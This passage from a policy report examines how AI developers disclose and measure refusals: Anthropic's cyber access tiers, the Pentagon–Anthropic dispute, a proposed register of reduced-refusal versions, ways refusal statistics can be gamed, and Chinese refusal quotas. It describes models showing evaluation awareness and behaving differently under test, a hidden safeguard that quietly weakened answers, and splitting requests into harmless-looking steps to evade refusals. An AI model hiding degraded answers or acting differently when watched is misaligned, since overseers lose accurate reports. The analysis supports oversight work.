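| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, developing exploits | Up to 75 |
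| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorized attacks on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

Anthropic still bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Its general usage policy also applies, and most participants must let the company retain their data. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access. It warns that approved users may still encounter mistaken refusals and blocks.

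A security engineer can tell from this page whether to apply, and a regulator can see roughly which refusals each tier lifts. But the page doesn't report the program's results. It omits the share of still-banned requests that are caught and the number of users admitted or removed. A count of organizations wouldn't be enough, because 100 organizations with Red Team Access could have anywhere from 100 to 7,500 users. Some participants announce their own access, as the security company ArmorCode did in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*), but these announcements don't show how many participants there are in total.

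Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's name alone which requests it will refuse for a given customer. The software firm IntuitionLabs, quoting the system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 kept Mythos 5's restrictions on dual-use biology, so a security company with access to that model could presumably still be blocked when asking about viruses.

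Outside testing of these versions covers some risks but not others. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, points out that outsiders reviewed a near-final version for other risks, such as autonomy. Anthropic had disclosed no such review for chemical and biological risks. An independent check is especially valuable when a company plans to relax its biology safeguards for some customers, because fewer protections remain if its own assessment is wrong.

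OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. OpenAI described the model as a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work, so readers can't assume that tests of the ordinary GPT-5.4 apply to it.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 described special access for life science companies with a legitimate use and adequate security. These companies would get a version that answers dual-use biology questions in detail but still blocks help with making weapons. Readers can learn from this description which refusals OpenAI lifted and which it kept, but not how reliably the remaining ones work.

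### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025, the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to replace Anthropic's usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

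On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

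Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

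On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority read the 2018 law behind that designation as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In its view, whether the law applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress hadn't meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes both opinions.

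On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Unless the full court reverses the panel, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

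### Contract terms and model behavior

The clause at the center of the dispute was a promise by the customer, not a setting in the model. Judge Lin called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Suppose an analyst had asked Claude Gov to match purchased phone locations with the browsing histories of a million Americans. The contract would probably have banned this as mass surveillance, but nobody could tell from the contract whether the model would have refused.

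| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The contract allows the use** | Work goes ahead | The model blocks permitted work |
| **The contract bans the use** | Only the customer's own compliance prevents it | The customer would have to break the contract and get around the refusal |

A company that publishes only its contract terms has not disclosed how its model behaves, because the terms and the model can change separately. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" as a contract term, the model already on the Pentagon's systems would have refused exactly as much as before. A developer could also train a new version to refuse less under the same contract.

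The lawsuit did involve one case in which a model blocked permitted work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to fix the problem. The government's lawyers still cited the episode as an example of what could go wrong in a war.

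They also feared that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a Justice Department lawyer argued that the Pentagon must be able to trust vendors to be forthright about the guardrails they install, according to Parloff's (2026) live account.

Judge Lin found little evidence that Anthropic would do this. The company can't alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon can test each replacement. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. These points are compatible, since the risk of a hidden change comes with each new version. That is when a customer most needs a list of changes and fresh test results. A developer can weaken answers without marking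 them, as Anthropic did with the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, though that was a commercial model it hosted itself.

Tests alone may not find a narrow hidden refusal, because the customer has to guess which subject to test. The Pentagon therefore has its own reason to want developers to disclose the refusals they add, while citizens who worry about surveillance have reason to want to know which ones they remove. A dated record of what each version refuses would help both groups.

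### What OpenAI, Google and xAI have disclosed

OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" within a day of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. After a backlash, OpenAI added bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety systems and would not give the Pentagon a model with its "guardrails off".

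That last statement is about the product, so readers can learn something from it that they can't learn from the contract terms. But it still leaves many possibilities open. For example, a model could refuse to help with biological weapons but not with surveillance, and it wouldn't count as having its guardrails off.

Google sells Gemini for Government, and xAI sells Grok for Government. Google's launch announcement in 2025 was mainly about price, tools and security certification. In its announcement that year, xAI offered custom models for national security customers. Such a model might refuse less, or it might only have more information about the customer's work. A legislator therefore can't tell from the words "custom" and "government" whether a company has removed any refusals.

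### Refusals as a check on power

One argument for disclosing these changes starts from the fact that governments have always needed many people to carry out illegal or abusive orders. A clerk told to compile a list of the president's critics can refuse, resign, warn a journalist or testify later. If software can compile the list, the official who ordered it needs far fewer people to agree. A model that declines the task restores a little of the resistance the clerk could have offered.

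Removing the refusal leaves no comparable trace, because nobody resigns and the model's answer looks like any other. Outsiders can't discover the change by sending test prompts because they have no access to the system. Unless someone recorded the removal when it happened, investigators might not learn later that an earlier version would have declined.

A lawful order can still be abusive. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, points out that US agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data and analyze it with AI, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. The Institute for Human Rights and Business asks who would interpret "lawful use", since a government may read its own powers broadly. So a refusal could prevent something that a court would allow but most voters would oppose.

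Refusals are a weak check, however. An agency could divide the list of critics into harmless-looking steps, as Trajectory Labs did with its cyberattacks, or it could use another company's model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Models also lack context, and refusals at the CDC hindered legitimate health work. The Internet Governance Project concludes that refusals built into a model are a crude instrument and that institutions should set the limits instead. But those institutions would still need to know which limits a developer had already removed.

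### The arguments against disclosure

Many people who accept all this still think elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious objection to letting a company overrule a government, but a much weaker one to disclosure, which gives the company no veto and gives elected legislators information they need to decide. The older procurement law already requires the secretary to notify congressional committees when excluding a supplier, and a similar notice could cover the purchase of a model with fewer refusals.

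Secrecy is a better reason for caution. A detailed entry could reveal an operation, for instance by showing that an agency suddenly wanted a model to discuss one type of missile in one language. Broad categories reveal much less. For example, the court record openly states that the Pentagon's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, but doesn't identify a target or method.

Disclosure might also help adversaries. A complete customer list would help thieves find organizations to target for access, and detailed scores on weapons tasks could help them judge what the model can do and whether stealing access is worth the effort. These are good reasons to withhold customer names and some test results, but they don't justify hiding the version itself. Its existence is often already public. Anthropic, for example, advertises Mythos 5.2 with a price list.

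Companies also have their own reasons to stay quiet. Judge Lin found that the government punished Anthropic largely for making the dispute public. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about the motive, but other vendors will have noticed what happened to Anthropic afterward. Companies may be least likely to disclose voluntarily when the customer is a government that objects to disclosure.

### A register of reduced-refusal versions

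A register could separate information that everyone may see from information that only a cleared overseer, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, should see. It would have one entry for each combination of model version and customer class. The table uses Claude Gov as an example, based on Anthropic's announcement and the court order.

| Field | Known about Claude Gov | Could be public | For a cleared overseer only |
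|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Custom models for government | Name, parent model, and whether the developer retrained it or lifted filters | Exact build and where it runs |
| Class of customer | US national security agencies | Type of customer and a rough number of users | Names of agencies and units |
| Categories lifted | Some refusals about classified material; no real-time blocking | Broad categories from a fixed list | Detailed rules and examples |
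| Rules that remain | Contract bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract limits and remaining refusals, listed separately | Classified exceptions |
| Approver | Not in the announcement | Job titles at the developer and the agency | Names and the legal reasoning |
| Date | In use from March 2025 | Month of first use and date of the next review | Exact dates, if they could reveal an operation |
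| Tests rerun | Same safety testing as other models, without results | Names of tests and large changes in results | Full results, including dangerous abilities |

The list of categories has to be fixed in advance, or a company could write "national security tasks" in every entry and disclose almost nothing. The categories should also be narrow enough to separate foreign intelligence from surveillance of a country's own residents, because the two raise very different questions for a legislature.

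A public entry about the tests could read: "We reran tests in 16 policy areas. Refusals fell by more than five percentage points in two, classified documents and cybersecurity." A reader could conclude that, at least on those tests, the change had not spread widely to other subjects. If refusals had also fallen on questions about stalking, the customer and the overseer would learn from the same entry that the retraining had gone further than intended.

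When a developer names the approver's position, the public knows whom to ask for reasons and can see whether the developer acted alone or at an agency's request. The review date matters because temporary exceptions easily become permanent, and a new model may be able to do much more with the same permission.

An internal test version needs a shorter entry. In the public part, the company could state that the version exists, how often it still refuses and, in general terms, what the tests found. The overseer would also see who can use the version, how the company protects it and when the company deletes it.

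When filing an entry, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret half, as Weidener and colleagues did for their secret prompts. If the government later declassified the text, anyone could check that nobody had rewritten it. The developer should add a long random string to the text before fingerprinting it, because outsiders could otherwise guess likely entries and compare their fingerprints with the published one.

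A developer could also leave a version out of the register. The overseer could look for missing entries by comparing the register with government contracts and with the models installed on government systems. This would not catch every version, because an agency can download an open-weight model and retrain it without involving any developer. The agency would have to register that version.

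## How published refusal figures can be gamed

Before a developer publishes a refusal figure, it decides what to count, which prompts to use and who grades the answers. Those decisions matter more once the figure has consequences, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is the popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government starts using it for control.

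A refusal rate may track a company's caution fairly well as long as outsiders ignore it. If customers start choosing models with low rates, or a regulator demands high rates on dangerous subjects, the company can either improve its safeguards or change how it counts refusals. Changing the count is much easier, and the company can do it without publishing any false numbers.

### Twelve refusal rates from one week of traffic

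Suppose a company handles 10 million requests in a week, in 2 million sessions from 400,000 users. Its main model refuses 60,000 requests, and a safeguard classifier blocks another 30,000. A further 90,000 go to a fallback model, and 120,000 end in partial compliance. Each row of the table adds one more kind of outcome to the count.

| What the company counts | Share of requests | Share of sessions with at least one | Share of users with at least one |
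|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 0.6% | 2.0% | 7% |
| Plus classifier blocks | 0.9% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Plus fallbacks | 1.8% | 5.5% | 18% |
| Plus partial compliance | 3.0% | 8.0% | 25% |

All twelve figures describe the same week, and the largest is about 40 times the smallest. A company that wants to look helpful can publish the smallest, 0.6%. If a regulator is worried about lax safeguards, the same company can truthfully report that it held something back from one user in four.

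The denominator can also grow without any new users. An AI agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task. If the company began counting 30 million of these automatic requests, and refused none of them, its refusal rate would drop from 0.6% to 0.15% even though nobody had received any more help.

Fixed definitions would prevent much of this gaming, especially if the company also had to publish the raw counts so that readers could calculate every rate themselves. But competitors can tell from raw counts how much business a company does, and definitions go out of date. The term "session", for example, is clear for a chatbot but means little for an agent that works overnight. When a definition has to change, the company can publish figures under both the old and new versions for one period, though it would have to count everything twice.

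### Turning refusals into something else

A company can also move outcomes from one row of the table to another. When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, the result is a fallback in Anthropic's apps but a refusal on the API, unless the customer has set up fallback. Suppose the classifiers trigger 80,000 times in the apps and 20,000 times on the API in a week. The company could report 20,000 refusals. If every API customer then turned on fallback, the company could report no refusals, even though the classifiers triggered just as often.

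Relabeling a refusal as partial compliance is harder to spot. Suppose the company with 60,000 model refusals retrains its model to answer 40,000 of those requests with two paragraphs of general background. Its headline refusal rate falls from 0.6% to 0.2%, but no additional users get the information they wanted.

Graders can catch this if they record whether each answer helped, as well as whether it refused. Finer categories take more work. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two AI reviewers to sort political answers from ten models into refusals, deflections and degrees of help. The reviewers disagreed on 463 answers, or 13.5%, and the researchers had to settle each one against written rules. People also labeled 480 answers as a check.

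### Picking the test and picking the result

A company has even more freedom to shape its refusal figures with test prompts than with live traffic, because it chooses the mix of prompts. For example, a model might refuse 0.1% of harmless cooking questions and 12% of harmless toxicology questions. Its false positive rate would be about 1.3% on a test with 900 cooking questions and 100 toxicology questions, but about 6% on a test with 500 of each.

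The system prompt can matter just as much. When Weidener and colleagues tested alternative system prompts, refusal rates for the three models not made by Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, so a company free to choose its own system prompt could substantially change the refusal rate it reports.

An outside body could choose the subjects of the test prompts, the share of prompts on each, and the system prompt. It would have to settle arguments about what a typical biologist or programmer asks, and precise results for each subject would require more prompts.

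A company can also run an honest test many times and publish the best result. Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models' capabilities by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of providers test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that should win about 64% of votes on the usual scale for such rankings. The researchers also entered private variants on the real site and found that a provider could gain an advantage even when its variants were identical or nearly so.

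A company can inflate its refusal score by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% on harmful prompts has about a 10% chance of scoring 95% or higher on a test of 300 such prompts. If the company tests ten equally good variants, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 95% is about two in three.

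A company could prevent suspicion by registering each test before running it and publishing every result. But this would reveal models it hasn't released. Developers also test constantly during training, so somebody would have to decide which runs are official.

### Training on the test, and models that recognize it

Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests on a subject. The developer trains it on the 500 questions in a test until it refuses 99% of them, which has little effect on its responses to other requests. The published refusal rate is now 99%, but the real rate is still about 70%. If an evaluator replaces a tenth of the questions with new ones, the model scores 96.1%, and if half are replaced, it scores 84.5%. The score falls to about 70% only if every question is new.

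The obvious defense is to use secret prompts and change them regularly, but outsiders can't judge whether secret prompts are fair. Sending a prompt through a company's API also reveals it to the company, so each prompt is fully secret only the first time it is used. New prompts may be harder than the old ones, so the evaluator also has to run them on an earlier model, if the developer still offers it, to tell whether a change in the results comes from the prompts or the model.

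Even a test that the developer has never seen can give a misleading score. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model treats a situation as a test, and of reasoning about being graded. The model doesn't always put this into words. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the model behaves the same way with real users, although awareness doesn't prove that it refuses more during tests.

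A published refusal rate can be too high if the model recognizes some of the prompts as tests. For example, if a model recognizes 40% of harmful test prompts as tests and refuses 99% of those but only 85% of the others, its measured refusal rate is 90.6%. In ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 85%. Evaluators could discard every answer in which the model mentions being tested, but if it mentions only half of the tests it recognizes, the measured rate would still be 88.5%.

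This distortion can be unintentional. It could also make a model look worse on harmless prompts, since a model that detects signs of a test may refuse a question it would answer for a real user. A catch rate from a test is best read as an optimistic estimate until someone has compared it with the rate in live traffic.

Samples of real requests and the responses users received would avoid most of these problems, because the company can't train on next week's requests and the model is unlikely to treat them as tests. As with prevalence estimates, this requires a very large sample and some loss of privacy. The company would also still choose the sample unless an auditor did.

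### Choosing a lenient grader

Suppose a model clearly refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, clearly helps with 20 and gives borderline answers to the other 80. A lenient grader who passes the borderline answers would report a catch rate of 98%, while a strict grader who fails them would report 90%. Readers who compared the failure rates, 2% and 10%, might conclude that one model was five times as dangerous as another.

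A published refusal rate depends partly on the rule used to identify refusals. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, identified refusals by searching for certain keywords in responses of up to 100 characters. This rule is reasonable for short, standard refusals, but a company that adopted it could lower its published rate by making its refusals longer. Pan and Xu guarded against this by also measuring the length and accuracy of responses.

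A developer can publish its grading instructions, keep the same grader from year to year and report how often the grader's results match human grading. Readers would also want to see some graded answers, but the answers that matter most may contain dangerous information. A developer that keeps the same grader can also train a model to produce wording that the grader passes. An auditor could check for this by regrading a small sample with a different grader that the developer hasn't seen.

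### Moving refusals to a layer that nobody counts

A company that publishes only how often its model refuses can lower that rate by moving refusals to a filter. If the classifier in the one-week example took over 50,000 of the model's 60,000 refusals, the model's rate would fall from 0.6% to 0.1%, even though users would be refused just as often.

Filters of this kind can account for a large share of the answers users can't get. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese chatbots on 80 politically sensitive questions, each written in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The researchers asked each version five times in March 2025 and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server to see where any blocking happened.

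| Chatbot | Questions that filters outside the model blocked at least once | Share of the 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

Someone who tested only a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model would have missed all 88 of its blocks. Doubao's low number doesn't mean it answered everything else, because the study counted blocks by filters, not refusals by the model itself.

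Users couldn't always tell when a filter had acted. Doubao's refusal text looked like a normal response, and Baidu-Chat sometimes showed only the first few words of an answer that had reached the browser in full. The filters that screened answers were also inconsistent. In 349 cases, one of them blocked a question at least once in five attempts, but only 29 of those cases were blocked every time. An auditor who asked each question once would have missed many of the other 320.

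The count should therefore cover everything that reaches the user, broken down by layer. Outsiders would struggle to produce that breakdown. Ablove and colleagues had to build a separate analysis method for each service.

### China's refusal quotas

China has the nearest thing to an official refusal quota. Its current standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It describes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 at random from each bank and check the model's responses by hand. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

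These percentages appear in an appendix of reference methods. The main text has none, and requires only that services refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. But the standard supports the registration that AI services must complete before a public launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis from a research institute in Bratislava, therefore treats the thresholds as more than advice.

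The standard's best feature is its pairing of the two refusal thresholds. It also has a separate bank of at least 2,000 questions, on which at least 90% of sampled responses must be free of 31 listed risks. A model that refused everything would presumably pass both this test and the 95% test, and fail only the 5% ceiling. A model that exactly met both refusal thresholds would have a Youden's J of 0.90.

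The drawback of a paired metric is that someone has to decide which questions belong in which bank. In China this decision is partly political, because the should-refuse bank has to cover subversion of state power and harm to the national image as well as terrorism and discrimination.

A company could still pass with a model that fails completely on one subject. The should-answer bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including health, China's history and China's political system. A model that refused all 20 questions about the political system and none of the other 480 would refuse only 4% of the bank, and it would pass about 95% of the time on a random sample of 300. Similarly, a model could answer all 20 questions on one of the 17 required risks, refuse everything else in the should-refuse bank, and score 96%.

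A separate threshold for each risk would expose such failures, but it would need far more questions. With 20 questions per risk, a model that truly refuses 97% of harmful questions on every risk would still miss the 95% threshold on at least one of the 17 risks about nine times out of ten.

The standard also doesn't prevent companies from training on the test. It suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model on it again, but no rule keeps those questions out of the assessment banks. Companies must update the assessment banks at least once a month, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions they must replace.

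CEIAS notes that the should-answer questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them. Some of the companies under test, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, also helped draft the standard. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, agencies now coach developers for the government's test.

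### How Chinese models behave

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the others. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general differences in technology can't fully explain it. But three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the study can't show the effect of the 2025 standard. Pan and Xu also caution that they haven't shown that regulation caused the gap.

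The models also gave false answers, which a refusal count would not distinguish from accurate ones. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Liu and colleagues asked newer models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions of each request. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 23% and 0%, respectively.

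The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without asking for help organizing anyone. When the researchers asked them to classify such requests, the models could usually distinguish criticism from organizing, so confusion between the two probably doesn't explain the refusals.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other places shrank by 42 percentage points. But 23% of the Chinese-language answers were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, though it stayed smaller than in English. Counting only refusals could therefore exaggerate how much more even-handed the models were in Chinese.

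CEIAS found a different kind of deflection when it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about many countries. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's foreign policy. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. The evidence is weaker than Liu and colleagues' because CEIAS asked each question once and used an AI grader, but the difference between languages is large.

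The standard doesn't define a refusal, so a tester could count a deflection as a refusal in one question bank and as an answer in the other. The same evasive reply would then help a model pass both tests. This gives companies a reason to prefer deflections, although none of these studies shows that the quotas caused the deflections.

### Whether imperfect numbers still beat none

There is still a case for publishing flawed figures rather than none, because they give outsiders something to check. Germany could fine Facebook for leaving out complaints because Facebook had to publish a count. China's quotas are weak, but they should still keep out a model that refuses every question.

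Inaccurate refusal figures can still be useful if their errors have little to do with how good the safeguards are, but they can be worse than having no figures if the company with the worst safeguards has the most to gain from gaming them. Suppose Company A has a true catch rate of 95% and reports 95%, while Company B has a true rate of 80%, switches to easy prompts and reports 98%. A regulator that can inspect only one company and trusts the published figures would always choose Company A because its reported rate is lower, whereas tossing a coin would lead it to Company B half the time.

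Imperfect numbers are therefore worth publishing when readers can break them down. In the one-week example, a reader who distrusts the 0.6% can calculate the 3.0% if the company lists each outcome separately, but not from the 0.6% alone.

Regulators can also discourage gaming by attaching fewer consequences to any single figure. A regulator could use refusal rates to decide where to look first, then check subjects it hasn't announced. This would be less predictable for companies than a fixed pass mark, and the regulator would need staff who can run the tests, but developers would gain less from perfecting one number.

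## What laws require and what auditors can check

A regulator that wants to check a company's refusal figures needs a legal right to see them. As of December 2026, none of the main European and American rules for AI developers explicitly requires companies to report refusal rates. Several cover changes in what a model refuses, but mostly those that affect catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and companies often give the information to an agency instead of the public.

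| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Refusal rate | Change in refusal policy | Retraining that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | No set figure | To the EU's AI Office, in the next model report | To the AI Office before release, if it undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable |
| DSA, for ChatGPT | General duties in force; the strictest depend on designation | No clear duty | To users, if the terms change significantly | Possibly in a risk assessment, after designation |
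| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No duty | To the public within 30 days, if the safety framework changes materially | To the public at release, if the new version is "substantially modified" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No duty | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US procurement guidance | In force for federal purchases | If the agency asks | To the agency, if the use policy changes | If the agency asks |
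| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

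The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, comes closer than the other rules to requiring developers to report refusals. A developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. The report must list the topics the developer intends the model to refuse, explain how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and include the system prompt. It must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, which would cover many reduced-refusal versions.

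The list describes intentions, so a company could list nerve agents and still have a catch rate of 60%. Developers also have to describe their safeguards and tests, and those descriptions may well include a catch rate. But the Code doesn't specify the prompts, the grader or the definition of a refusal, so the AI Office might be unable to compare two companies' figures.

The Code requires a developer to update its report before releasing any deliberate change that would seriously undermine its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Retraining a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious would clearly require an early update. Retraining that doubled refusals of harmless medical questions probably wouldn't, because the Code deals with large-scale risks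 such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been a borderline case because Anthropic still wanted the model to answer requests about AI development, only less well. Anthropic could therefore have left the subject off a list of refused topics without lying. The AI Office might have learned about the safeguard elsewhere in the report, but only if Anthropic had described it there.

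Developers have to make little of this public. They must publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The Act also exempts AI systems made exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it probably wouldn't cover a European counterpart of Claude Gov.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. That is far above the DSA's threshold of 45 million, but the strictest duties begin only four months after the Commission designates a service. In early 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

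Even then, refusals fit the DSA badly. The law defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking information that users provide. When ChatGPT declines to write something, it isn't removing a user's post, so OpenAI could plausibly leave refusals out of its moderation reports. Account suspensions fit the definition much better. The DSA also requires a company to tell users about significant changes to its terms, but a model can start refusing a subject without one.

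Designation would require the company to assess its risks and undergo an independent audit every year, and to give approved researchers access to data. The company would also have to assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Retraining ChatGPT to stop refusing requests for election disinformation might count as launching such a feature. However, the company can publish the assessment as late as three months after it receives the audit report, so the public might not read about the change until a year or more after it happened.

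### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

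When they release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish a report that covers restrictions on its use, summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify how much retraining makes a modification substantial, so the developer judges that first. A developer that loosened a filter could argue that it hadn't modified the model. Anthropic's rewrite of Fable 5's biology classifier, for example, did not change the main model.

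California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. A developer's decision to make a model refuse less is not an incident, even if it later contributes to one.

The law's ban on misleading statements may be more useful for refusal figures than its reporting duties. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. If a company voluntarily published a 99% catch rate for requests about biological weapons, knowing it had tested only easy prompts, the state's attorney general could have a case. The ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and it wouldn't apply to a false claim about over-refusal.

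New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, where California gives them 15 days. It doesn't require developers to disclose refusal rates either.

Illinois has gone further on verification. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits each year from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits check compliance, so an auditor will mostly compare a company's conduct with its legal duties and its own promises, and can't fault the company for missing a catch rate it never promised.

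Anthropic and OpenAI have backed competing bills in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported a version requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the findings. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. A federal law may also override state laws. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was clearly better than passing no bill.

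### Federal purchasing and the White House accord

The federal government asks about model behavior mainly when it buys models. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on how to do this. Vendors must give agencies an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for more, including details of training, system prompts, filters and tests for bias.

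A refusal rate could be good evidence of neutrality. Suppose an agency sends a model 500 requests to criticize one party's policies and 500 matching requests about the other party's. If the model refuses 4% of the first group and 12% of the second, the agency has found a difference that a system card might not mention. But the guidance doesn't require this test, and the answers go to the agency, not the public. The order also lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, where reduced-refusal versions are most likely.

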